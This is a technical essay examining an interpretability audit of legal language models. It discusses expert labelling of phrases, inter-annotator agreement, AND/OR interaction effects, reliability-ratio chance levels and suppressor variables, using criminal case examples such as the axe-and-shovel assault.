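| hit | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| with a shovel | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| injuring | 0 | 0 | 16 |
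| death | 1 | 0 | 15 |

On average, two voters picked at random agree on 87% of these phrases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two voters, is about 0.80 for this table, which is high.

The three votes for "hit" as relevant are hard to explain. A lawyer who held Andy responsible for Bob's attack would have to count the shovel too, and nobody did. We can't determine the voters' reasons from the totals, but they may have missed who did the hitting or thought that hitting is generally relevant to assault.

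In the punch case, all 16 voters labelled "causing" as relevant. The word describes no act or injury, so they must have been thinking of the whole statement that the punch caused a coma. They were labelling the word as used in its sentence, but masking hides only the word. The same case mentions "anger" twice. No voter labelled the first mention as relevant, where anger spreads between the two men, but three labelled the second as relevant, where Andy throws the punch "in anger".

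Chen and colleagues publish the votes for three cases with ten phrases each. The vote was unanimous for 21 of the 30 phrases, including all ten in the robbery case, and no majority was smaller than 13 to 3. The voters had between two and twelve years of legal experience. Three had been criminal trial judges for more than eight years, and two were still studying for master's degrees. The totals do not identify the voters, so a reader cannot tell whether the judges were in the majority on the other nine phrases.

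### Majority or graded labels

A majority label is the same whether the vote was 13 to 3 or 16 to 0. If the 16 voters were a random sample of lawyers, a 13–3 vote would be compatible with support from 57% to 93% of the profession (a 95% confidence interval), and a unanimous vote with support from about 81% or more. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The auditor could use the vote shares as graded labels, so that "had an argument" counts as 19% relevant. This keeps the disagreement visible, but 19% could mean that most lawyers think the argument matters slightly, or that a few think it matters a great deal. To find out which, the auditor has to ask each expert how much the phrase matters. Graded labels also work poorly for forbidden phrases, because a rule that Bob's acts must not count against Andy does not allow them to count a little. For these phrases, it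 is clearer to keep the label and report how many experts disagreed.

### When a quarrel matters

Whether "had an argument" is relevant depends on the legal question. The audit concerns only the name of the charge, and an argument beforehand does not usually change whether biting someone is assault. It can still be evidence of motive or intent, and it may affect sentencing. In some legal systems, provocation can also reduce murder to manslaughter, so the conflict in the guide's example of a stabbing "during a conflict" could affect the charge.

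Another case in the audit shows the problem more clearly. Andy attacks Bob with a kitchen knife and kills him, and SaulLM answers "First-degree Murder", which counts as correct in the audit. The description contains emotional words such as "fury", like those the researchers added to some cases as distractions, and "fury" counts as irrelevant. But in many US states, first-degree murder usually requires premeditation, and sudden rage can be evidence against it. If "fury" lowered a model's score for this charge, that might be consistent with the law, but it would count against the model in the audit.

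The forbidden labels in Andy's case also rest on the assumption that he isn't legally responsible for Bob's acts. The text introduces Andy and Bob as "the defendants" who deceived Charlie together, and many legal systems can hold a person responsible for an accomplice's acts if the two had a common plan. The shortened text mentions no plan to attack Charlie, so the majority's reading is reasonable, but a lawyer with the full file might want to check for one.

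Chen and colleagues tried to avoid such disputes by having experts select simple, uncontroversial cases and by leaving aside subtle differences between countries' laws. Elsewhere they write that they evaluated 100 "randomly selected" samples for each task. Both statements can be true if they drew the samples at random from a pool of simple cases, but they do not describe such a pool. Choosing simple cases makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means that the high agreement in the three published votes is little evidence of how lawyers would label ordinary cases.

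### What a list of good reasons leaves open

Most datasets of human explanations record only the text that supports an answer, called a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven such datasets, on tasks from film reviews to medical trials. They note that a rationale should be sufficient for the answer but need not include all the evidence, so they had annotators mark everything that supported the answer for some of the test data.

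Even with a complete list of the supporting phrases, an auditor can't tell whether an unmarked phrase is harmless background or something that must not influence the answer. If lawyers had highlighted only the reasons for convicting Andy of assault, "morning" and "with a shovel" would both have stayed unmarked. The forbidden label distinguishes the two, so the auditor can check whether the model relies on a forbidden phrase. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not cover every kind of problematic phrase, so a model that ignores all the forbidden phrases may still have other faults.

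The labels also apply to single phrases, while the explanation is about combinations. The 2024 version of the audit includes a case where Andy threatened Bob and took his smartphone. "Threatened", "took" and "smartphone" are all relevant to robbery, but taking a phone without threat or force would normally be theft, so a lawyer would expect "threatened" and "took" to have a strong joint effect. The labels cannot record this, and a model that answers "Robbery" whenever someone takes something would do equally well when judged by them.

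Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, collected labels for combinations of phrases. Their dataset, SpanEx, has 7,071 examples that require comparing two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. Three annotators linked phrases across the two texts and marked whether they had the same meaning, were opposites, or differed in how general they were. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" as opposites.

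When all three annotators had linked the same two phrases, they usually agreed on the type of link, with kappa between 0.71 and 0.92. Part of this agreement came from the rules. The annotators saw the correct answer, and they had to mark at least one pair of opposites if it was "contradiction" and could not mark any otherwise.

They agreed less on where the phrases began and ended. For longer phrases in one of the two source collections, all three annotators marked only 24% of the links exactly alike. The figure rose to 65% when their phrases only had to overlap by a word at each end of the link. This supports the audit's decision to fix the phrases before the vote, but the vote cannot show whether the other lawyers would have chosen the same ten phrases.

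Labelling every combination of ten phrases is impractical, but there are only 45 pairs. Experts could pick out the few pairs whose phrases should matter only together, such as "threatened" and "took", and the auditor could check whether the model has those interactions.

### How much lawyers disagree

DeYoung and colleagues found kappa values between 0.62 and 0.85 on six of their datasets. They expected high agreement on the seventh because medical doctors had marked the evidence, but they did not measure it. Later work on legal texts shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement.

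Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the facts that mattered in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One had worked at the court as a case lawyer and the other was a visiting law professor. Applicants often allege violations of several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the experts marked the facts separately for each article, 76 times in all. They also predicted each outcome rather than being told it, because disagreeing with a known outcome could bias the reasons they gave for it.

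The average kappa was only 0.24, with individual values from −0.03 to 0.56. The audit's voters were not necessarily three times as consistent, because they only had to sort ten phrases from a case chosen for its simplicity. Xu and colleagues' experts could mark any of the roughly 2,800 words in an average case, and one marked about 30% more text than the other. The audit also includes cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but none of the three published votes is about one of them.

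Much of the experts' disagreement came from unclear questions. The court's database sometimes omits secondary allegations, and the average kappa was 0.09 for these and 0.28 for the others. Kappa was also lower for the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, because the experts did not know which part was at issue. Longer fact sections also led to less agreement. Xu and colleagues report that agreement was higher when the experts predicted different outcomes, but they describe the coding of this variable in two incompatible ways, so the finding is uncertain. It is still plausible that two lawyers can pick the same facts and draw opposite conclusions, and that phrase labels would not show this.

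Disagreement among experts also limits how closely any explanation can match them. Xu and colleagues compared the experts' markings with the words that an attribution method highlighted for six BERT-based models. The kappa values were between 0.09 and 0.12, far below the 1 of perfect agreement but closer to the 0.24 that the experts reached with each other. Models that also read the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their highlighted words matched the experts' no better. The models may have been right for the wrong reasons, or the attribution method may have misrepresented how they made their predictions.

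### The labels describe the task

The labels are ground truth about the task, not the model. All 16 voters would have called "with a shovel" forbidden regardless of its effect on SaulLM's score.

Expert opinion and tests of faithfulness can diverge widely. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then extracted the supporting text with two methods. The better one, MaRC, did well on tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.61 for keeping the prediction when only the extracted text remained and 0.78 for weakening it when that text was removed, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random extracts (higher is better). But a legal expert who read MaRC's extracts from ten cases found that in seven they neither supported a violation nor gave enough information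 to conclude that there was one. For the other method, the number was nine.

Part of the problem was that many extracts were unreadable fragments, such as nouns without verbs or lists of numbers. A lawyer cannot judge whether such a fragment is a good reason, even if the model responded to it. The audit's method mostly avoids this problem because people choose the phrases in advance.

The labels also apply to the complete case, which the experts read before deciding that the shovel must not count against Andy. The single-phrase AND effect of "with a shovel", however, comes from nearly empty versions of the case. A lawyer asked what crime Andy committed in such a version could refuse to answer, but the audit still scores "Assault".

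Labels can also fail to match the task. Namazov and colleagues checked an older dataset from the same court and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases marked "no violation" were real examples. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it never decided whether there was a violation.

There is only weak evidence that a language model can label the phrases as an expert would, though using one would be cheaper. Namazov and colleagues had three models from 2023 and 2024 judge 30 sets of extracts and compared their judgments with the expert's. The best kappa was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may do better, but a model could also share the audited model's weaknesses, for example by treating any weapon as evidence against the defendant.

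### A labelling protocol

The following procedure keeps the labels independent of the explanation and shows how much the result depends on them.

1. **State the legal question.** Specify the defendant, the charge and the country's law, and whether the labels concern guilt, the choice of charge or the sentence. Say whether one defendant's acts can count against another.
2. **Test the instructions.** Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts work independently on a few cases, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines, and repeat this until they had covered twelve cases. Leave such pilot cases out of the audit.
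3. **Label before anyone sees an explanation.** The experts should read the complete case but not the interactions. Someone who already knows that "death" has a large negative effect may look for a reason to approve or condemn it.
4. **Have the experts work separately.** Ask each for a label, a short reason and any pairs of phrases that should matter only together. Allow the answer "it depends", and ask what it depends on.
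5. **Keep each person's labels.** Publish the votes for every case, with a measure of agreement.
6. **Repeat the scoring under minority labels.** Score the explanation with the majority labels first, then with each expert's own labels. For 16 experts this means 16 more scores per case, but no new runs of the model. Report the lowest and highest scores along with the majority result.

If only the vote totals are available, as in Andy's case, the auditor can switch the labels of the most disputed phrases instead. "Had an argument" and "hit" each had three votes for "relevant", so the auditor would score four versions: the majority labels, one with each phrase's label switched, and one with both switched. "With a shovel" stays forbidden in all four.

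## Scoring the explanation against the labels

Once the auditor has the interactions and the expert labels, they calculate how much of the explanation agrees with the experts. Chen and colleagues express this as a single percentage, the reliability ratio.

### The scoring rules

An AND interaction is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase; otherwise, its whole effect is unreliable. A joint effect of "bit" and "slightly injured" is therefore reliable, but a joint effect of "bit" and "with a shovel" is not.

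For an OR interaction, the rule divides the effect equally among the phrases in the set and counts only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable:

reliable part = effect × (relevant phrases in the set / all phrases in the set)

In Andy's case, one OR effect of 0.053 belongs to a set of five phrases, four of them relevant. Dividing the effect equally among the phrases makes about 0.042 of it reliable and 0.011 unreliable. Chen and colleagues defend the equal division by pointing out that Shapley values divide joint effects the same way.

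The ratio then compares absolute sizes:

reliability ratio = total size of the reliable effects / total size of all salient effects

These are six of SaulLM's effects on its score for "Assault" in Andy's case:

| Interaction | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | +0.47 | reliable |
| "bit" | +0.33 | reliable |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | +0.10 | reliable |
| "death" | −1.04 | unreliable |
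| "with a shovel" | +0.93 | unreliable |
| "injuring" | +0.19 | unreliable |

The sizes of the reliable effects add up to 0.90 and those of the unreliable ones to 2.16, so the ratio for these six effects is 0.90 / 3.06 = 29%. For all the salient effects, it is 41.5%. With their signs kept, the three unreliable effects add up to only +0.08, because "death" nearly cancels the other two. The phrases about Bob therefore make up 71% of the six effects by size but hardly change the total when the whole text is visible.

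An auditor should report both the signed total and the total of the absolute sizes. Absolute sizes are better for finding faults, because two large errors in opposite directions can cancel in a signed total, and the next case may contain only one of them. The signed total is needed to tell whether Bob's acts changed the result for Andy.

### Patterns that the rules misjudge

An AND interaction that joins a relevant phrase to an irrelevant one counts as fully reliable. Suppose a model raises the score for "Assault" by 2 when "bit" and "morning" are both visible, and by nothing when only one of them is. This model gets 100%, even though "bit" has no effect without "morning". A model that adds 1 for "bit" and 1 for "morning" does respond to "bit" alone, but it gets 50%.

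In the audit's robbery case, for example, a joint effect of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counts as reliable because "belongings" is relevant. Chen and colleagues are stricter when they discuss a pedestrian detector in the same paper, saying that joint effects of pedestrian patches and background patches may be unreliable. An auditor can check how much this matters by dividing AND effects equally among their phrases as well, while still rejecting every set with a forbidden phrase.

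The OR rule has a different weakness. It counts half of a positive OR effect for "with an axe" and "with a shovel" as reliable, but that effect means the score rises if anyone has a weapon, which is the shortcut the audit is meant to find.

Neither rule depends on the direction of an effect. If "with an axe" lowered the score for "Assault", the effect would still count as reliable. In another case from the audit, Andy punches Bob repeatedly and Bob later dies. The word "died" has a reliable effect of −0.39 on one model's score for its answer. This may be legally correct, since a death can point to a more serious charge, but the labels can't be used to check it because nobody asked the experts whether each phrase should raise or lower the score. Adding that question to the labelling form would take little extra time.

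### The ratio expected by chance

A reliability ratio means little unless the auditor knows what ratio the same rules would give if the effects were unrelated to the labels. Chen and colleagues do not report this chance level, but the auditor can calculate it by counting.

Take n phrases, of which f are forbidden and i are irrelevant, and draw a set of k phrases at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) possible sets, and C(n − f, k) of them contain no forbidden phrase. Of these, C(i, k) consist only of irrelevant phrases and fail for that reason. The chance that an AND interaction of order k is reliable is therefore

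[C(n − f, k) − C(i, k)] / C(n, k)

In Andy's case, this is (15 − 1) / 45 = 31% for pairs. For an OR interaction of any order, the average reliable share is r/n, where r is the number of relevant phrases.

The three cases with published votes have very different chance levels:

| | Andy's case | Punch case | Robbery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, irrelevant, forbidden | 4, 2, 4 | 4, 6, 0 | 3, 7, 0 |
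| AND, one phrase | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| AND, two phrases | 31% | 67% | 53% |
| AND, three phrases | 17% | 83% | 71% |
| AND, four phrases | 7% | 93% | 83% |
| OR, any number | 40% | 40% | 30% |

In Andy's case, larger AND sets are less likely to be reliable because they are more likely to include one of the four forbidden phrases. The other two cases have no forbidden phrases, so larger sets are more likely to be reliable, as they have more chances to include a relevant phrase. If all 1,023 possible AND effects had the same size, the ratio would be 6% in Andy's case and 94% in the punch case, even though nothing about the model differed.

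A higher ratio in the punch case therefore does not by itself show that a model reasons better there. The scoring can also favour complex interactions, which Chen and colleagues say usually generalise worse than simple ones. In a case without forbidden phrases, it nearly always counts complex AND interactions as reliable.

A real explanation mixes interactions of different orders and sizes, so its chance level is an average of the figures in the table, weighted by strength. If half the strength lies in single phrases, a quarter in AND pairs and a quarter in OR interactions, the chance level is 38% in Andy's case and 47% in the punch case.

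The auditor can calculate the exact chance level by keeping the effects fixed, reassigning the labels to the phrases in every possible way, and averaging the resulting ratios. There are 3,150 possible assignments in Andy's case, 210 in the punch case and 120 in the robbery case, and none requires running the model again. The share of assignments that match or beat the real ratio shows how likely a ratio at least that good is by chance. When two or three phrases dominate the explanation, the ratio varies widely between assignments, so a single case rarely proves much and the auditor should pool many cases.

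### A faultless judge can score below 100%

Suppose a judge has to decide whether Andy committed assault and can be shown two phrases, one describing Andy's act and the other Bob's. The judge scores "Assault" at 0 when shown neither phrase, 2 when shown only Andy's act, 0.5 when shown only Bob's act, and 2 when shown both.

The 0.5 is a sensible guess, because a fight makes it a little more likely that Andy did something too. When Andy's act is visible, the judge no longer needs to guess, so Bob's act makes no difference and its deletion effect is 0.

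With AND effects alone, the explanation is +2 for Andy's act, +0.5 for Bob's act and 2 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5 for the pair. The −0.5 cancels the +0.5 from the judge's guess when both acts are present. Both effects involve a forbidden phrase, so the guess and its cancellation each count against the judge, and the ratio is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 67%.

An equally exact explanation has an AND effect of +1.5 for Andy's act and an OR effect of +0.5 for the two acts. Half of the OR effect is reliable, so the judge's ratio is (1.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 87.5%, still 12.5 points short of a perfect result. The search for the smallest total would choose this explanation, because its effects have a total size of 2.0, compared with 3.0 for the other. No explanation can have a smaller total, because the effects must add up to the full score of 2.

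Two other judges are useful comparisons. The first makes a bolder guess of 1.6 from Bob's act alone, but it also ignores his act once Andy's is visible. The second has a real fault because it always adds 0.5 for Bob's act.

| | Cautious guesser | Bold guesser | Faulty judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with Andy's act only | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score with Bob's act only | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Score with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
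| Deletion effect of Bob's act | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ratio with AND effects only | 67% | 38% | 75% |
| Ratio with the smallest total | 87.5% | 60% | 62.5% to 75% |

The faulty judge has a range because several explanations tie for the smallest total. With AND effects only, the faulty judge has the highest ratio of the three. After the search, the cautious guesser has the highest ratio and the bold guesser has the lowest, even though their decisions on complete cases are equally good.

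The ratio depends partly on how a model behaves when most of the case is missing. This can be useful, since a model that convicts Andy on Bob's acts alone may do badly with incomplete files. But the ratio is a poor measure of whether Bob's acts influence the judgment on a complete file. The deletion effect measures that influence directly and separates the faulty judge from the other two. Because deletion effects can miss OR patterns, the auditor should also compare the judgment on the complete text with the judgment when all the forbidden phrases are hidden.

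### Phrases that cancel noise

A good model may also have a better reason than guessing to use a phrase that experts would reject. A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the right answer by itself but helps a model remove noise from another input that does. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves only the brain signal, so the best model gives both sensors equally strong weights.

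Suppose the brain signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 3. The sensors read 4 and 3, and the model correctly answers 4 − 3 = 1. With zero as the baseline, the effects are +4 and −3. If an expert labels the second sensor irrelevant, the reliability ratio is 4 / 7 = 57%, even though the model is always right. In another example from the same paper, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel with no information about the answer as on the informative channel. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the correct answer from 0.83, for the informative channel alone, to 0.92.

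Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example of a suppressor. A disease may be related to blood pressure and not to age, but normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. They argue that experts cannot simply use their knowledge to approve or reject a model from such explanations, because suppressors often look wrong to an expert. The same objection applies to scoring interactions against expert labels.

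Deleting the phrase doesn't show whether it is informative about the label either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a problem with one informative input and one suppressor. Most of the popular attribution methods they studied gave the suppressor some importance, as did tests that measure how much worse predictions become when an input is removed. In the heartbeat example, removing the heartbeat sensor makes predictions worse because the other reading still contains the heartbeat.

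*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example closest to Andy's case. A patient has eaten breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Suppose the reading is 135. After a breakfast with 30 units, a healthy patient would average 97 and a diabetic one 137, so diabetes is likely. After 110 units, the averages are 129 and 169, so the breakfast accounts for the reading. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of the chance of diabetes when the breakfast was large. Someone who saw only the explanation of the model's prediction might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

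Charlie's death could work like the high reading. It suggests a graver charge than assault, but Bob's blow with the shovel explains the death. A reader who ignored every phrase about Bob would have no explanation for the death and might charge Andy with killing Charlie. To judge Andy correctly, the reader has to use Bob's acts to rule Andy out as the killer.

SaulLM's two largest effects fit this account. "Death" lowers the score for "Assault", and "with a shovel" nearly restores it. But the same numbers could come from a model that reacts separately to any weapon and to any death, without connecting either to Bob. Chen and colleagues consider only the second reading.

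### When cancelling noise excuses a forbidden phrase

Martin and Haufe argue that data alone cannot show whether an input is a suppressor or a real influence, and that the analyst has to know what causes what. An auditor of legal cases has an advantage because they can read in the text who did what. They can write versions of the case in which the events change together, and check whether the score for Andy changes when it should not.

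Suppose Andy's own acts contribute 2 to the score. A careful reader uses Bob's blow only to explain the death. A model with crude cancellation always adds 1 for the shovel and subtracts 1 for the death. A model with a weapon shortcut adds 1 for the shovel and ignores the death.

| Complete version of the case | Careful reader | Crude cancellation | Weapon shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob does nothing and Charlie lives | 2 | 2 | 2 |
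| Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and Charlie dies | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and Charlie lives | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The careful reader's use of the forbidden phrases is excusable, because nothing Bob does counts against Andy in any version. Using the shortcut is not excusable, since crude cancellation gives the right result in the original case but fails when the blow appears without the death. Subtraction is safe in the brain recording because the heartbeat always reaches both sensors, but in criminal cases a blow with a shovel and a death often occur separately.

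The excuse also doesn't apply to a phrase that helps the model by predicting the answer. People who attack someone together probably often face similar charges. If so, details like Bob's shovel would help a model guess the other attacker's charge in most of its training cases, but would mislead it in cases like this one, where Andy and Bob did different things.

Comparing accuracy on different sets of cases can expose this. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image models to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on some of the pictures. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random cat-dog pair correctly. Models trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats scored 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 in tests where it was equally common on both animals. Models trained with the watermark on half of each scored about 0.89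 on both tests.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to its area. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training accounted for at most 3%. These methods score pixels, so explanations based on interactions might do better, but the result is a good reason to test the model's accuracy as well as read its explanation. To run that test for Andy's case, the auditor would need cases in which the second attacker's weapon is unrelated to the defendant's charge.

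The law may also forbid a model to use an attribute even to correct for that attribute's influence. Haufe and colleagues (2024) discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work or to remove the influence of sex from other information about the applicant. A rule against discrimination might allow the second use, but a rule against using the attribute at all would allow neither. The instructions to the experts should therefore say whether "forbidden" means that Bob's acts must not count against Andy or that the model must not use them at all. Only the first meaning allows a model to use the shovel to explain the death.

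### The ratio as a training target

Chen and colleagues suggest using the reliability ratio to improve models. Training would give more weight to cases with a correct answer and a low ratio. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the reward would increase with the ratio.

If the score were used as a training reward, its flaws would affect what a model learns. The careful reader would lose reward for using Bob's blow to explain the death, and might learn to ignore the blow and blame Andy. A model could also raise its ratio without reasoning any better by responding to "morning" only in combination with "bit".

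They also make a safer suggestion, which is to use the unreliable interactions to find weak spots and then train the model on altered cases that target those spots. The three versions of Andy's case would suit this well, because the correct charge for Andy is the same in all of them, however an auditor scores the interactions.

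## What the audit of legal models found

Chen and colleagues audited four open models: two general ones, Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B-Instruct for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The cases came from two English collections, LexGLUE (cases from the European Court of Human Rights) and LegalBench, and three Chinese ones, CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN. They tested the general models on all five collections and each legal model on those in its own language, for a total of 15 model-collection pairings. With 100 cases per pairing and 1,024 masked versions per case, the audit needed about 1.5 million model runs.

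### The main result

Chen and colleagues conclude that "over half of interactions" gave unreasonable or wrong grounds for the models' judgments, although the judgments were correct. More precisely, unreliable effects made up over half of the total strength of the salient interactions, because the reliability ratio measures the interactions' strength, not their number. The judgments were correct because the audit kept only cases that the model had judged correctly.

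How bad this result is depends on the chance level. In the cases that Chen and colleagues show in detail, the experts usually marked two to four of the ten phrases as relevant, which puts the chance level for single-phrase and OR effects between 20% and 40%. A model with an average ratio of 45% would be consistent with the headline result and still do better than chance.

### The axe and the shovel

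SaulLM's ratio in Andy's case was 41.5%. The model's two largest effects, for the forbidden phrases "death" and "with a shovel", nearly cancel and sum to about −0.1.

That does not show that the model reasons soundly, because other unreliable effects remain. Chen and colleagues print about 30 effects for this case, with a total size of about 6.7. When their signs are kept, the reliable effects add up to about +2.2 and the unreliable ones to about +1.0. Roughly a third of the net push towards "Assault" therefore came from effects that are unreliable by the experts' labels. That share is still a concern, but it is smaller than the 58.5% that the ratio suggests.

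BAI-Law answered "Intentional Injury", also correctly, and its ratio was 44.5%. "Slightly injured" had an effect of +0.33, "bit" +0.17 and "death" −0.43. In both models, "death" had the strongest effect and counted against the answer.

Both ratios are barely above the 40% expected by chance here for single phrases and OR effects. Reshuffling the labels among SaulLM's strongest effects would typically move its ratio by about ten points either way, so neither result differs clearly from chance. In this one case, the ratio provides no evidence that the models favoured facts about Andy over facts about Bob.

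### Other cases and their chance levels

The other published cases look different. In the case where a punch left a man in a coma, the ratio was about 77% for both models. The ratios ranged from 31.9% to 67.8% in three further cases involving a second person's actions, and from 32.6% to 87.1% in three more with emotional wording.

Chen and colleagues publish the experts' votes for only three cases, but most of the labels in the others can be inferred from their diagrams. For example, if a third of an OR effect among three phrases counts as reliable, one of the three phrases is relevant. The chance levels below follow from the number of relevant phrases and apply to single-phrase and OR effects. In some of the last six cases, one or two labels are guesses, and each wrong guess would change the chance level by ten points.

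| Case | Chance level | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe and shovel | 40% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Punch and coma | 40% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Robbery of a judge | 30% | 81.4% | 78.9% |
| Killing with a kitchen knife | 30% | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud on a greedy victim | 20% | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft through a mobile phone | 30% | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| Fatal fist fight | 40% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Thief stabbed by his victim | 20% | 63.7% | 31.9% |
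| Fraud about a criminal record | 30% | 52.5% | 42.2% |

The ratios are furthest above chance in the robbery and the kitchen-knife killing, by 36 to 57 points, and the punch case is not far below them. In the axe case and the phone theft, both models' ratios are close to chance. Ranking the cases by raw ratio would give a different order, since BAI-Law's 31.9% for the stabbed thief is the lowest figure in the table but is further above chance than its 44.5% in the axe case.

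The 18 ratios average 57%, against an average chance level of 31%. These examples are not a random sample, so they cannot refute the headline result. They do show that a model can rely mainly on relevant phrases in some cases but not in others, a difference that cannot be seen in an average over 100 cases.

Unreliable effects can also be strong even when the ratio is high. When the robbery victim was a lawyer, a police officer or a programmer, the phrase "a day's work" had an effect of 0.55 to 0.62 on SaulLM's score for "Robbery". That is about three to five times the effect of the victim's occupation, which the audit discusses as a possible source of bias.

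Some of the labels are open to dispute. In the fraud on a greedy victim, "false information" counted as irrelevant, although deceiving the victim is normally part of the offence. In the case of the stabbed thief, "threatened" counted as irrelevant, even though one model output "Robbery" and a threat is often what separates robbery from theft. In the phone theft, "mobile phone" counted as irrelevant. That phrase had an effect of 0.85 on BAI-Law's score, so relabelling it as relevant would noticeably raise the model's ratio.

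### Effects that cancel each other

Chen and colleagues also measure how far positive and negative effects offset each other:

cancellation = 1 − (|sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects|) / total size of all effects

The vertical bars mean that the sign of each sum is ignored. For the effects printed in Andy's case, the two sums are about 2.7 and 0.5, so the cancellation is 1 − 3.2/6.7, or about 52%. These are the averages for the 15 pairings:

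| Model | LexGLUE | LegalBench | CAIL2018 | LeCaRD | LEVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98.25% | 75.31% | 78.00% | 78.70% | 78.40% |
| DeepSeek | 96.18% | 83.10% | 82.46% | 65.58% | 77.58% |
| SaulLM | 29.97% | 76.60% | – | – | – |
| BAI-Law | – | – | 62.67% | 85.38% | 83.72% |

The paper reports cancellation of over 60%. That holds for 14 values, but SaulLM's value on LexGLUE is 29.97%. The highest values in the table are those of the two general models on the same collection. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They interpret cancellation as a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgment and say that more reliable large models usually show less cancellation, but four models of similar size cannot establish such a trend.

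If 20 effects of equal size, half of them AND and half OR, had random signs, the formula would give 75% on average. With 50 such effects, it would give 84%. Nine of the 15 values lie between 75% and 84%, so the signs are about as mixed as random signs would be. This fits the suggestion that many of these effects are noise. But the noise may not come from the model's reasoning, because calculating AND effects magnifies small irregularities in the scores.

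Effects can also cancel when a model reads a text correctly. The model understood the negation in "not bad", and this produced large opposing effects. The AND effects were −0.2, −2.0 and +3.2, so cancellation was 1 − 1.0/5.4 = 81%.

The formula also has a technical flaw. Its result depends on whether a single phrase's effect counts as AND or OR, even though "all of the set" and "any of the set" mean the same thing for one phrase. One of the explanations of "not bad" with the smallest total had an effect of −1.8 for "bad", and an AND effect of +3.0 and an OR effect of −0.2 for the pair. If −1.8 counts as an AND effect, the cancellation is 72%. If it counts as an OR effect, the AND effects add up to +3.0 and the OR effects to −2.0, and the cancellation is zero. Adding all the effects together before ignoring the sign gives 80% either way.

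The values near 100% on LexGLUE may have a simpler cause than ambiguity. Apart from the small effects that the audit drops, the AND and OR effects add up to the difference in score between the complete text and the text with all ten phrases hidden. For Qwen, that difference was at most about 2% of the total strength of the effects. Hiding all ten phrases may therefore have changed the score very little, and the background text could have been enough for the answer.

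### Simple interactions and long reasoning

The audit also found that interactions among few phrases dominate, both overall and among the reliable interactions. Chen and colleagues compare this to a bag-of-words model, whose output doesn't depend on word order.

They also take it as evidence against long chains of reasoning, although the models had no chance to write one. The order of an interaction is a poor measure even of reasoning inside the model, because it counts phrases, not steps. Suppose a stolen car belongs to "the only brother of the defendant's mother", which counts as a single phrase. A model may need several steps to work out that the owner is the defendant's uncle, but the phrase's own effect has order 1. Conversely, a rule that applies only when all ten phrases are visible has order 10, although a program could check it in one step by counting the visible phrases.

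The choice of phrases lowers the interaction order further. Because Andy's and Bob's names always stay visible, a model that correctly connected the shovel with Bob would still show a single-phrase effect for "with a shovel".

Pure noise would put the most strength into sets of about six phrases. Small sets dominated instead, which suggests that noise is not the main source of the strongest effects.

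*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, takes the opposite view of simple interactions. It treats them as more reliable than complex ones because earlier studies found that they generalise better and withstand noisy inputs. According to the audit's appendix, too, complex interactions usually generalise worse. If simple interactions count as guesswork and complex ones as noise, no result could be evidence in a model's favour.

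### How far the results reach

The four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all predate 2026. Chen and colleagues present the audit as a warning about possible faults, not as a benchmark for ranking models. That is fair, given that their cases were shortened and selected.

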